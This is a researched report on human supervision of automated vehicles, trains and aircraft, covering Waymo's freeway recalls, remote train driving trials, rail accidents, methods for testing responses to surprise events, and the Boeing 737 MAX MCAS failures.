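The details for April to June come from Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which gives two causes. The cars failed to recognise the construction zone, or they gave too much weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. Passenger Elliot Slade recalled seeing construction signs, lights and police in the distance while the car sped up, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

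The filing doesn't record whether any of these 13 cars sent a request for help, and Waymo and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) haven't settled the question in their published statements on the November incidents. If a car didn't recognise the construction zone, it failed silently, and no assistant would have received a request.

The car that tried to pass the traffic break may have failed in the same way. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* that police use traffic breaks to let crews clear debris or an accident ahead. The first one he encountered confused him, but he understood that he should stay behind the police. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before officers blocked it. Its software may have treated the patrol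 cars as slow traffic with a gap beside them, but that is conjecture.

Speed makes remote assistance harder on a freeway, even when a car requests help. If an answer takes 30 seconds, a car at 65 mph travels about 870 metres in that time, which could take it from the first cone to the workers. At 25 mph it would travel 335 metres. The June update made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone, which gives both the software and any assistant more time. It also allowed more remote assistance after a car had entered such a zone.

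Since a car may not recognise that it needs help, the assistance centre should be able to contact the car first. Staff could check planned closures against the cars' routes and keep the cars away, and software could raise an alarm when a car's position is inside a closed section. Waymo said in June that it had made operational changes to identify planned closures better. Unplanned closures are harder to handle, but the centre could still pass a report from the police or a passenger to every car nearby. Seven cars entered closed lanes on one day in May. If several of them used the same stretch of road, an alert after the first incident might have kept the others out.

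### The state order and the November recalls

The DMV said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly driven into zones with workers in them. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the order also bars driverless testing on the state's freeways. Waymo must show that its corrections work before the DMV will lift the order. The DMV told CBS News that the November incidents happened despite the changes Waymo made after May.

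One of the recalls that Waymo filed on 19 November concerns closed freeway lanes. The company counted eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. Rivers reports that the recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. Waymo kept the cars off freeways as a temporary fix, and on 30 November it was still working on a permanent one.

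The other recall covers junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Waymo followed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer, and the car was then in a collision. Waymo finished the update for this recall on 6 November. The safe response is clearer here than on a freeway, because a car at a junction can usually wait until the officer comes back into view or an assistant answers.

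Waymo is continuing its freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. They can respond when the software misses a closed lane, whereas a remote assistant can't respond without receiving a question. But, like the Uber operator in Tempe, they have to keep watching even though they seldom have to intervene.

### How the companies answer their critics

The companies reply that assistants advise the vehicle and the automation remains responsible for driving safely. Several told Markey's office that a vehicle would reach a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over, if it lost contact or the delay grew too long. That is the right principle, and it means a dropped connection need not be dangerous. But it doesn't protect against an assistant giving a wrong answer over a good connection, or against a hazard the car hasn't recognised. In the San Francisco power cut, some cars also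 appear to have waited in traffic lanes instead of pulling over.

Waymo also says, according to Rivers, that its cars are involved in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The figure may be right, but it depends on choices Waymo made, such as which human drivers and roads to compare with and which crashes to count as serious.

The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* gives some independent support. The newspaper's analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled last year, but the company had put more cars on the road. The analysis compares Waymo with its own past, so it can't confirm the claim about human drivers.

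A low crash rate is a strong reason to value these cars, and people who want to ban them have to explain why they would accept more crashes by human drivers. But crash statistics are little help in judging remote assistance, because neither the closed-lane incidents in the November recall nor the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin involved a crash. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, but Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record on passing school buses may be ten times worse than that of human drivers. Its overall record could still be much better than theirs.

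Past miles also give less assurance when the software keeps changing. Koopman argues that if the school-bus behaviour was new, Waymo's earlier miles had been driven with different software and did not predict it. Waymo's recall filing supports this, since the fault first appeared with the August 2025 release.

### What a standard could require

No US federal standard governs remote assistance. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry and is preparing legislation. His office's report concentrates on licences, overseas staff and network delay, which are easy to measure. But in the queue example, the wait after ten minutes is about a thousand times as long as the delay on Waymo's overseas connection, and a rule that limited only network delay would not shorten that wait. It would make more sense to limit the total time from the car's request to the response, including for the slowest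 responses on the busiest days.

Smith has campaigned for four years to add a minimum requirement to SAE International's definition of a minimal risk condition, so that stopping in a live lane would not automatically qualify. He and Matt Wansley have also called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed assistants and too few crews to retrieve stranded cars. They want local officials to take part because local police and firefighters have to work around the cars.

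Koopman proposes something like the penalty points on a human driver's licence. A company whose cars kept breaking the same rule would have to suspend operations or avoid the situation until it had a working fix. California's freeway order works much like this, but it came after a second series of incidents. If a threshold had been set in advance, Waymo and the DMV would have known in May how many more incursions would end the freeway service.

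Regulators could also ask each company to report how often its cars request help, how often the assistants are wrong and how long the slowest answers take. The UN rules rely on manufacturers' own safety arguments, which would need these figures. Companies may fear that a high request rate would make their cars look less autonomous. But a low rate is not always a good sign, because it can also mean that cars fail to ask for help when they need it, such as before driving into a closed lane.

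## What is different about trains?

Trains are easier to automate than cars because they run on a fixed path that other traffic mostly stays off, and because stopping is the safe response to nearly every fault. But a train takes so long to stop that a person who brakes only after seeing the danger is often too late. If it stops between stations, several hundred people on board may also be unable to get out safely.

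### Stopping and being stopped

Steel wheels grip steel rails much less than tyres grip a road. A passenger train braking at 0.8 metres per second squared, a typical rate for normal full braking, needs about 750 metres to stop from 125 km/h. A car braking at 4 metres per second squared, the upper target for an automatic stop under UN Regulation 157, needs about 150 metres from the same speed. Heavy freight trains usually need much longer distances than passenger trains, and wet leaves on the rails increase the stopping distance of any train.

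A driver can't count on seeing 750 metres of track, so railways don't rely on sight. A yellow signal means that the driver must start braking for a red one that may still be out of view. This gives the driver plenty of warning, and on many lines equipment brakes the train if the driver doesn't. But if the signalling is wrong, a driver looking out of the window rarely has enough time to make up for it.

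A stationary train can't run into anything, but its passengers may still be in danger. In a tunnel they may have no light or ventilation, and smoke can't disperse, so a metro driver with a fire on board normally tries to reach the next station. Even in the open, stranded passengers eventually let themselves out. In icy weather in March 2018, passengers stuck near Lewisham, in south London, climbed down onto tracks that were still live and open to other trains. When this happens, staff have to stop the other trains too, which strands more people.

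### What a vigilance device proves

The simplest protection against a driver collapsing is a dead-man's device, a pedal or handle that the driver has to hold down. If the driver lets go, the train brakes. It won't catch a driver who falls asleep with a foot resting on the pedal, so many trains also have a vigilance device, which adds a timer. A typical one works like this:

1. The timer restarts whenever the driver moves a control or presses and releases the pedal.
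2. If the driver does neither for about a minute, a light comes on or a buzzer sounds.
3. If the driver still doesn't respond within a few seconds, the train brakes to a stop.

With a 60-second timer and 5 seconds to respond, a train at 125 km/h would travel almost 2.3 kilometres before the brakes came on. The device can therefore stop a train whose driver has lost consciousness, but it works too slowly to protect against a missed signal.

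Pressing the pedal proves that someone is there and can move a foot, but not that the person knows what the last signal showed. Drivers press it so often that it becomes a habit, as NS, the Dutch national passenger railway, discovered by accident in a trial of remote driving. *Results of GoA1 remote controlled stabling* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the remote driver's desk had a button instead of the usual pedal. Drivers kept missing it, and the train made so many unintended emergency stops that after the first day a driver on board took over the device. The remote drivers were awake and busy learning a new system, so these stops were false alarms. If drivers rely on habit to press the pedal when they are alert, they may also press it out of habit when they are not.

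Later in the trial, a driver braked slightly after a yellow signal, as the train-protection system required, but said afterwards that he had not consciously registered the signal. He mistook the red signal that followed for another yellow and announced it as yellow. The driver on board stopped the train before it reached the red signal.

Warnings in the cab don't guarantee that the crew will understand the situation. Papadimitriou and colleagues cite a 1987 accident near Baltimore in which the crew of a Conrail train apparently ignored warning lights and sounds and did not realise they were going too fast.

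### Supervising a train that drives itself

A more demanding check would be to ask the driver what the signal shows. NS tried something close to this when it combined remote driving with automatic operation, in which software accelerates and brakes the train while a driver supervises. *Results of remotely monitored stabling* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) describes how cameras on the train read each lineside signal, and the driver in the control centre confirmed the reading or typed in the right colour and number.

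The software could identify a signal reliably only 30 to 40 metres before the train reached it. At 125 km/h that left the driver about one second to look at the signal, compare it with the reading and enter any correction, which the drivers generally couldn't do. The researchers suggest better sensors or a speed of 80 to 100 km/h, but slowing down alone would help little, since a train at 80 km/h covers 40 metres in 1.8 seconds. To give the driver ten seconds at 125 km/h, the software would have to read signals almost 350 metres ahead.

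Only two drivers took part, both very familiar with the system. They said supervising felt much like driving, because they had seen the automation brake properly many times. One admitted to getting distracted more easily with less to do. One also had to brake for a red signal because the automation had not started to. The automation normally braked rather late, so a driver could not immediately tell late braking from no braking. Both were hesitant about supervising it remotely when it ran close to its limits.

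Interviews with two people don't measure attention, but these fit the pattern of complacency found in cars and aircraft. A 2012 simulator experiment by Naomi Dunn and Ann Williamson suggests a partial remedy. Participants drove one of two equally monotonous train routes, and those whose task took slightly more thought kept up their performance much better. Small tasks that require drivers to think about the line ahead may therefore keep them more attentive than a pedal does. At Volpe in 2012, Robert Sumwalt of the NTSB similarly said that automation in general should "make sure the operator is paying attention".

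### The collision at Fort Totten

Even an attentive operator may have no way to know that the automation is wrong. The Washington Metro located its trains with track circuits, which use the rails to detect whether a stretch of track is occupied. On 22 June 2009, a track circuit near Fort Totten station failed to detect a train. According to the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), faulty electronics produced a stray signal that looked like the normal signal for empty track.

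The undetected train, number 214, stopped because it was no longer receiving speed commands. Its operator assumed he was waiting for the train ahead to leave the station, the usual reason for such a stop. Train 112, following under automatic control, also stopped briefly, and its operator told her passengers there was a train in front.

At 4:57:20 p.m. the system restored a speed command of 55 mph to train 112, which accelerated towards the stationary train. Forty-eight seconds later, the collision cut the power to the track. The collision killed the operator and eight other people on her train, and emergency vehicles took 52 people to hospital.

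Investigators found her emergency brake button pressed in, so she had evidently tried to stop. She had only a few seconds to act after she saw the train and realised it wasn't moving. If her train could brake at 1.3 metres per second squared, for example, it would have needed about 230 metres to stop from 55 mph, plus 25 metres for every second she took to react. She had known a train was ahead, but a new speed command normally meant it had moved on, and an operator who questioned every such command would bring a busy metro to a halt.

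Maintenance staff had a much better chance to intervene. After two near-collisions near Rosslyn station in 2005, the Metro had developed a test that would have revealed the fault, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew about it. Control centre staff were used to false indications. The NTSB's example of a controller's screen for this part of the line shows two circuits indicating trains that weren't there. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the equipment failure and the Metro's failure to use the test throughout the system, not anything the operator did.

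### Missing speed limits on the Cambrian line

On the Cambrian lines in Wales, a computer at a control centre sends each train its permission to proceed and its maximum speed, which appear on a screen in the cab. There are no lineside signals. In October 2017 the computer should also have been sending seven temporary speed restrictions, all meant to give people at level crossings enough time to see a train coming.

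In *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) explains what went wrong. The computer restarted itself late on 19 October, as it did ten to twelve times a year. Each restart erased the restrictions from its memory, so another system had to reload them. That system had failed, probably because of a corrupted database.

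Before trains could run again, a signaller had to check the restrictions on a display against a printed list. But the display depended on the failed system and still showed the restrictions from before the restart, with green flags showing that they were in force. Even a careful signaller would have found that the display matched the list. The only clue on the display was that the flags had all returned at once, when they should have returned one by one, and nobody had asked signallers to watch for that.

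Three trains ran the next morning without their drivers reporting a problem. The fourth went through a 30 km/h restriction near Barmouth at about 80 km/h, and its driver then told the signaller that his display was not taking account of the restrictions (RAIB interim report, *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line, 20 October 2017*, 2018). Nobody was hurt, but a person at a crossing who can see 250 metres along the track has 30 seconds' warning of a train at 30 km/h and only 11 seconds at 80 km/h.

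The driver could recognise the error because railway rules required drivers to read about temporary restrictions in a weekly notice, and this one had been in place since 2014. The first three drivers may have missed the discrepancy, or noticed it and said nothing. Even the fourth reported it only after his train had gone through too fast, so drivers' knowledge was more useful for discovering the fault than for preventing its effects.

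The human check had also discouraged a better design. For a French high-speed line, engineers had changed the same kind of computer to keep restrictions through a restart, so nobody had to check them. The supplier, Ansaldo STS, saw no need to do this in Wales because signallers would look at the display. A human check adds little protection if it relies on information from the equipment being checked. When staff restored the system, they used a better check, sending a test train through slowly while its driver confirmed that each restriction appeared in the cab.

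### The work that remains on driverless lines

Some driverless lines have an attendant on the train. Attendants on London's Docklands Light Railway help passengers, work the doors and can drive from a control panel at the front if the automation fails. Attendants who drive only after failures get little practice, so the railway has to schedule practice for them.

On lines with no staff on board, this work moves to the control room. *Control centre development for Automatic Train Operations* describes staff who monitor a whole fleet, diagnose and clear faults remotely, and drive individual trains from a distance if necessary. They can restart a computer remotely but can't free a jammed part. When a coupling between trains stuck in a Dutch test, the driver on board had to fix it, and Braakman and colleagues point out that a driverless train would have nobody to do this. The railway then has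 to send someone to repair the train or drive it by hand, or use another train to push it clear.

Evacuation is harder to manage from a distance. After the collision at Fort Totten, the operator of train 214 walked back through the cars, moved passengers away from smoke, opened a door with the emergency release and climbed down among the injured. He asked the control centre to cut the power because people were on the ground. At first the controllers could hear him but he couldn't hear them. They cut power to the neighbouring track at 5:10 p.m., about 12 minutes after the crash.

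With no staff on board, controllers would have to do as much of this as they could through cameras and loudspeakers, which the accident might have damaged. They need a quick way to stop trains and cut power on every track that passengers could reach. They also need enough staff to deal with many stopped trains at once, because one failed train holds up those behind it and a power failure can stop the whole line. The power cut in San Francisco caused a similar problem for Waymo, whose remote assistants received more questions than they could handle.

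### Driving trains from a distance

Remote driving could save staff the journey to a stranded train. Europe's Rail's *Migration scenarios for Remote Driving* (2026) treats it both as a fallback for driverless trains and as useful in its own right. For instance, remote driving could spare drivers the trip to a distant yard to fetch an empty train.

A video delay of 150 to 200 milliseconds is much less of a problem for a remote driver on a main line than in city traffic, where Tesla limits its remote drivers to 10 mph. That was the usual delay in the NS trial, in which drivers in Utrecht made 92 runs between June and September 2025, covering about 750 kilometres. The train was about 116 kilometres away, on a busy line near the German border, and ran at up to 125 km/h with a safety driver on board. It moved at most 7 metres during the delay, compared with the 750 metres it needs to stop. A remote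 train driver also doesn't have to steer.

Driving remotely made it harder to see and to judge speed. The cameras made red and yellow signals hard to tell apart, and in a small comparison the driver on board recognised signals sooner than the remote driver. Several drivers reached 132 km/h without meaning to, which they blamed on not feeling the train's movement. Stops at a platform sign were off by only 0.3 metres on average, probably because stops before and beyond the sign cancelled each other out, but some missed by more than 20 metres. Three drivers reported a higher mental workload that did not ease during the day, and two had symptoms that suggested mild motion sickness.

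Safety drivers intervened twice because of signals, or once every 375 kilometres, which is a poor record for a railway. One intervention was for the misread red and the other was for a flashing yellow that a remote driver didn't recognise, although the trial report's summary counts only one. Each remote driver was new to the job and had only three training runs, so practice could improve the record, as could better cameras.

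If the connection failed for two seconds, the train braked to a stop. This happened repeatedly at one spot near Enschede before the team discovered that a music festival with 17,500 visitors was overloading the mobile network. A train full of stranded passengers using their phones might cause a smaller version of the same problem while a remote driver was trying to move it. Braakman and colleagues recommend reserving network capacity for remote driving.

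Swiss Federal Railways tested remote driving at low speed in early 2024, when 24 drivers moved a locomotive around a Zurich yard from a desk elsewhere. *Results of remotely controlled shunting* (Rappo, Wyss and Napoli, 2026) reports an average delay of about half a second. Drivers could cope with the delay at up to 30 km/h as long as it stayed fairly steady, because they could allow for a constant lag but not a sudden one. The paper recommends controls that shake when the wheels slip, and pictures clear enough to show signals and obstacles at least 100 metres away. A locomotive braking at 0.8 metres per second squared from 30 km/h stops in about 43 metres, so a driver who saw an obstacle 100 metres away would have almost seven seconds to react.

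Trials are also under way in Germany. Alstom demonstrated remote driving of a commuter train in a Munich depot on 29 January 2026, according to Railvolution's *DB and Alstom test remote driving for commuter trains* (2026). *ARTE*, by Bekehermes, Arslan and Naumann, describes a driverless diesel test train that staff could control from a tablet.

NS has gone furthest towards using remote driving as a backup. In the trial described in Europe's Rail's *Results of automatically stabling* (2026), a train without passengers drove itself among ordinary traffic, and a remote driver could take over. NS's earlier remote-driving runs show that a person can drive a working train from another city, but they deliberately excluded equipment failures and emergencies. A remote driver called in as a backup would more often have to move a faulty train, possibly with worried passengers on board and nobody there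 to describe what had gone wrong.

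## How can a design be tested against events nobody expects?

Designers can't write a test for an event nobody has thought of, but they can test how people respond to a surprise. Trials with a few dozen people can expose a bad design, but they are too small to show that a driver or pilot is as reliable as many safety calculations assume. Boeing relied on such an assumption about pilots in the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed.

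### Why surprise is hard to test

A particular event can fully surprise a person only once. After a simulated car has failed to brake for a pedestrian, the participant watches for pedestrians, and probably for other surprises too. A researcher who wants 60 first responses therefore needs 60 people, not 20 people who face three events each. Even the first time, participants know they are in an experiment and expect something to happen.

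Unanticipated events are hard to test for because once an engineer writes an event into a test plan, the designers know about it and can prepare for it. One partial solution is to have a separate team invent events, keep them secret until the design is finished, and then test how the design performs. But this covers only events the testers can think of, and each event can be used only once, because the designers will fix whatever problems it reveals.

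### What each method can show

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| First-exposure simulator trial | Whether people respond to a surprise, how fast and how well | No real danger, and one result per person |
| Freezing a simulation to ask questions | What people know about the scene at that moment | Doesn't show what they would do |
| Test track | Responses in a real, moving vehicle | Few kinds of hazard are safe to stage |
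| Hidden driver posing as automation | Behaviour with a system that doesn't exist yet | The "automation" drives like a person |
| Field data | Real surprises to real users | Rare events, with little record of what the person knew |
| Structured search | Combinations of faults worth testing | Doesn't show how people would respond |

A small trial in which participants meet an event for the first time can reveal a lot about a poor design. *Human Factors Information and Processes*, a review for the FAA (Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz, 2024), describes a French simulator experiment in which air traffic control told pilots to speed up and descend. The automation instead levelled the aircraft to stop it from going too fast. Only seven of 16 pilots worked out what was happening and reduced speed, after 18 seconds on average. When the display showed the conflict between the pilots' settings and the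 automation, all of them responded appropriately.

Experimenters can freeze a simulation during uneventful driving and question people about the traffic without exposing them to a surprise event. But people who have answered such questions once may start to memorise the traffic, so researchers should keep the questions out of first-exposure trials or leave them until the end.

In a test-track study published in 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues had people supervise a highly reliable automated car for about half an hour. The vehicle in front then changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Of the 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking at it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, so an attention camera would not have detected a problem. The drivers apparently expected the car to deal with the object.

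In a hidden-driver study, the participant sits in what looks like the driver's seat of an automated car while a concealed person does the driving. Researchers can use it on public roads and for long enough to see real boredom or sleepiness. They can't ethically stage a dangerous failure in traffic, though, so the method is better for studying how people behave before an emergency than how they respond to one.

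Field data avoid the artificiality of an experiment, but they can overstate how well people will catch the faults that remain. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf, in *Considering human/machine interactions*, point out that engineers use safety drivers' interventions to find and correct dangerous behaviour in test cars. Suppose a car's software has 100 dangerous faults and its safety drivers readily notice 90 of them. Engineers correct those 90, and interventions become rare. The remaining ten are the ones safety drivers are bad at catching, so a safety driver is now much less useful than the earlier record of successful interventions suggests.

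### Searching for combinations

Many accidents come from combinations of ordinary faults and circumstances. In *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems*, Feary and Roth argue that safety analysts should search for such combinations before screening out the ones that look unlikely. They recommend looking for misleading sensors, interacting faults, conflicting goals and situations that no procedure covers.

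An analyst could do this in five steps:

1. Choose a component or a piece of information that can fail.
2. List every system that uses it.
3. Work out what each of those systems would then do, and what the operator would see, hear and feel.
4. Put all these signs together and ask what the operator would think had happened.
5. Add a complication, such as a second fault or a colleague in training, and repeat the analysis.

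The Boeing 737 that crashed near Amsterdam in 2009 shows what such a search might find. Its crew knew that the radar altimeter on the captain's side had failed. They did not realise that the autothrottle was using its readings, and these faulty readings made the autothrottle reduce thrust too far. The display showed the same label for the behaviour they expected and the behaviour they got. Feary and Roth report that Boeing knew of the sensor fault but did not consider it a safety hazard. An analyst who listed everything that used the altimeter would have reached the autothrottle at the second step of the search.

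Analysts cannot examine every combination of events. A system with 100 possible faults has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, not counting differences in weather or crew. Analysts have to choose which combinations to examine, and they will tend to choose ones they can already imagine.

### Do simulator results hold on real roads and in real cockpits?

Simulators seem better at showing which of two designs is quicker to use than at predicting exact times. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson, Victoria Banks and Neville Stanton compared 26 drivers in a simulator with 12 who used a Tesla's Autopilot on a motorway. Both groups handed over and resumed control when prompted. The times in the two settings were strongly correlated, but drivers on the road generally resumed control faster. The handovers were calm, so we can't tell from them whether the same holds in an emergency.

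Evidence from aviation is less reassuring. The designers of TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, expected pilots to begin a manoeuvre within five seconds of an instruction. In one early simulator study, pilots took between one and seven seconds. Cardosi and colleagues report that pilots in a later study, with a 40-second advance warning and several instructions per session, took less than two seconds on average.

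In 2007, James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT Lincoln Laboratory reported that radar recordings of real encounters around Boston showed pilots responding as promptly and strongly as the designers had assumed in only 13 per cent of cases. In 63 per cent they moved in the right direction but more slowly or gently, and in 24 per cent they moved the opposite way. Some may have had good reasons, such as seeing the other aircraft. But a designer who relied on the simulator times would have badly overestimated how closely pilots follow the instructions.

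Cardosi and colleagues advise treating simulator performance as a "best case", because fatigue, workload and company culture affect pilots in service. This rule is sensible for safety calculations, but the motorway result shows that it doesn't hold for every measure.

### How much can a small trial prove?

Suppose 20 people face a hazard for the first time and all of them handle it. The true success rate could still be well below 100 per cent. To find the lowest rate that the result supports at 95 per cent confidence, solve

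pⁿ = 0.05

where p is the success rate and n the number of people. For n = 20, p is 0.86. If only 86 per cent of drivers could control the car, 20 successes in a row would still happen about one time in 20.

| First exposures, all successful | Success rate supported | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 20 | 86% | 14% |
| 29 | 90% | 10% |
| 60 | 95% | 5% |
| 299 | 99% | 1% |
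| About 30,000 | 99.99% | 0.01% |

A single failure weakens the claim considerably. Nineteen successes out of 20 support a success rate of only 78 per cent.

Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, a manufacturer can use 20 successes out of 20 to support a rating of "normally controllable". That rating means that at least 90 per cent of drivers can avoid harm, but showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take 29 successes out of 29. These figures also assume that the participants are a random sample of the people who will use the car, but volunteers who arrive rested and sober for a daytime appointment are not representative of those people.

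A safety case, the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to use, may need far more than this from a human backup. Suppose an aircraft system fails once in 100,000 flight hours and the failure is fatal unless the crew respond correctly. The strictest class in the US air traffic risk scale that Feary and Roth reproduce covers events that happen less than once in a billion hours. To meet that target, crews could respond wrongly to at most one in 10,000 of these failures. Demonstrating this would take about 30,000 pilots, each facing the failure for the first time and all responding correctly. Sixty flawless trials could not rule out a crash rate almost 500 times the target.

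Nobody will run 30,000 trials, so it is better to rely less on the crew. If an independent automatic protection deals with 999 of every 1,000 failures, the crew can mishandle one in ten of the rest and the aircraft still meets the target. Twenty-nine successful trials would then be enough, provided they include the cases the protection misses, which may be unusually hard.

Safety analysts can also estimate human error without a trial, by assigning a probability of error to each step of a task. Feary and Roth write that such methods work best for practised, routine tasks, while the greatest risk probably comes from unusual situations. In other assessments, analysts assume that the operator will do the right thing.

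### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing made that assumption about software called MCAS. The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. MCAS countered this by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, to push the nose down. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS acted again five seconds later if the nose still seemed too high.

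MCAS determined this from a sensor that measures the angle at which air meets the aircraft. The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight, so a faulty sensor could make it push the nose down again and again.

This happened to a Lion Air flight from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Both aircraft crashed within minutes of take-off, killing all 346 people on board. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compares what Boeing had assumed about pilots with what the crews did.

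| What Boeing assumed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots would readily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement | The same faulty sensor also set off several other alerts |
| They would immediately adjust the stabiliser to relieve the force on the controls | The Ethiopian captain only partly countered the first movement; the Lion Air crew countered more than 20 but not all of the last few |
| They would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser | Neither crew did so at the first movement; the Ethiopian crew later cut the power to the stabiliser, but it seems to have been on again shortly before the crash |
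| The response would need no exceptional skill or strength | The Ethiopian crew had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level |

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column get heavier and saw the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause this, so the pilots got none of the other alerts that the fault would trigger.

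Around take-off on the real flights, the captain's control column began to shake, which normally warns of a stall. The airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed, and alerts flagged both disagreements. The Ethiopian crew also got a general caution. These signs all appeared before MCAS first moved the stabiliser, and each suggested a different problem.

Boeing expected pilots to respond immediately, and FAA guidance allowed it to make that assumption. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The report contrasts this with the four seconds assumed in a federal guideline. That figure was already doubtful by the early 1980s, when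 researchers recommended, based on simulator studies, allowing 8 to 11 seconds for an urgent alert: two or three to notice it, five or six to decide and one or two to begin acting.

Boeing's doubtful assumption that crews would deal with an unwanted MCAS activation also led it to leave out equipment that would have made the crew's response less important. Because of that assumption, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". According to the House committee, that rating was too low to require a second sensor.

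Boeing had considered the failure but had not tested whether crews could recognise it among the other alerts. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing later told the committee that its experts had discussed repeated MCAS activation and decided that crews could manage it with well-understood techniques.

On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew handled the same fault. After the automatic system had activated several times, the captain noticed the pattern and cut power to the stabiliser, and the crew completed the flight by adjusting it by hand. If Boeing had tested only that crew, it would have recorded a success. Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the NTSB, said the agency's report addressed the gap between the assumptions and what crews faced, and did not analyse the pilots' actions.

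The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, which come to four demands:

- Boeing should reassess the MAX with every alert that could accompany a failure, and change the design, procedures or training where necessary.
- Makers of other airliners should do the same, and the FAA should alert foreign regulators.
- The FAA should develop ways to check assumptions about pilots' responses, then build them into certification.
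- It should develop standards for systems that show crews which problem to deal with first, then require such systems.

### What has changed in certification?

Boeing changed MCAS to compare the readings from both sensors and to act only once each time the nose rises too far. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020 and required pilots to train for it in a simulator. These changes make the failure less likely and easier for the crew to handle.

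A US law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA's operational evaluations to include airline pilots with varying experience, including some from foreign airlines. Cardosi and colleagues support using more airline pilots, because test pilots are poor predictors of how ordinary crews behave. But they and the FAA staff they interviewed were wary of including foreign pilots, whose different training and languages make the results harder to interpret. This is a problem in a test with two or three crews, but it is a reason to test more crews rather than leave out foreign pilots, since manufacturers sell airliners all over the world and both MAX crashes involved foreign airlines.

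*Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025), published by the aircraft manufacturers' association GAMA, follows European guidance in recommending three to five crews for certification tests. The crews should include some pilots with close to the minimum experience and others with more than 3,000 hours. Nobody who helped write the test plan should take part, and training beforehand should not dwell on the failure the crews will face. The advice is not binding, and GAMA allows company pilots with airline experience to replace airline crews if the certification authority agrees.

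Testing five crews is enough to find a common problem. If a display confuses half of all crews, there is a 97 per cent chance that it will confuse at least one of the five. If it confuses one crew in 20, the chance is only 23 per cent. Such tests are therefore useful for improving a design, but they are very weak evidence that nearly every crew will respond correctly.

The harder part of the NTSB's advice had still not been fully carried out in 2024. Cardosi and colleagues found no valid method or data source that could reliably predict how pilots would behave in service, and they listed checking manufacturers' assumptions about response times and errors as a research gap.

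### Measuring improvisation

Most of these tests measure whether people carry out a known response. To learn whether a design helps people improvise, researchers need problems with no prepared answer. They could present two groups with the same unfamiliar failure, give only one group a display of what still works, and compare how many people in each group keep control and find a safe way to finish the journey. They should score the result rather than how closely people followed a procedure.

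One such scenario is not enough, however many people face it. If 200 pilots all land an aircraft with a particular combination of damage, the trial provides strong evidence about that combination but covers only one of the countless problems that could arise. In the Delft experiment, varied practice helped pilots with a new control problem but had no clear effect on an unrelated one, so a result from one scenario may not hold in another. Testing 20 different scenarios with ten people each would give better evidence about novel events in general than testing one scenario with 200.

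The other source of evidence is counts of interventions in service. SETP's *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale*, a talk for test pilots, is about a scale for rating interventions. The scale could help to produce these counts if analysts also applied it to harmful interventions. They would need to record whether a procedure existed, because a pilot who follows a checklist well has not improvised.

Suppose analysts review ten million journeys and find 40 interventions that prevented an accident and 15 that caused one. The net benefit is 25 accidents avoided. Even if the analysts judged every case correctly, counts this small vary so much by chance that the underlying figure could be anywhere from about 10 to 40. If a procedure covered 30 of the 40 successful interventions, only ten are evidence of improvisation, and software might one day handle the other 30.

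These numbers are invented because nobody publishes real ones. Robotaxi companies have refused to say even how often their cars send requests for remote help. A regulator could require operators to report every intervention in a common format, along with the number of journeys.
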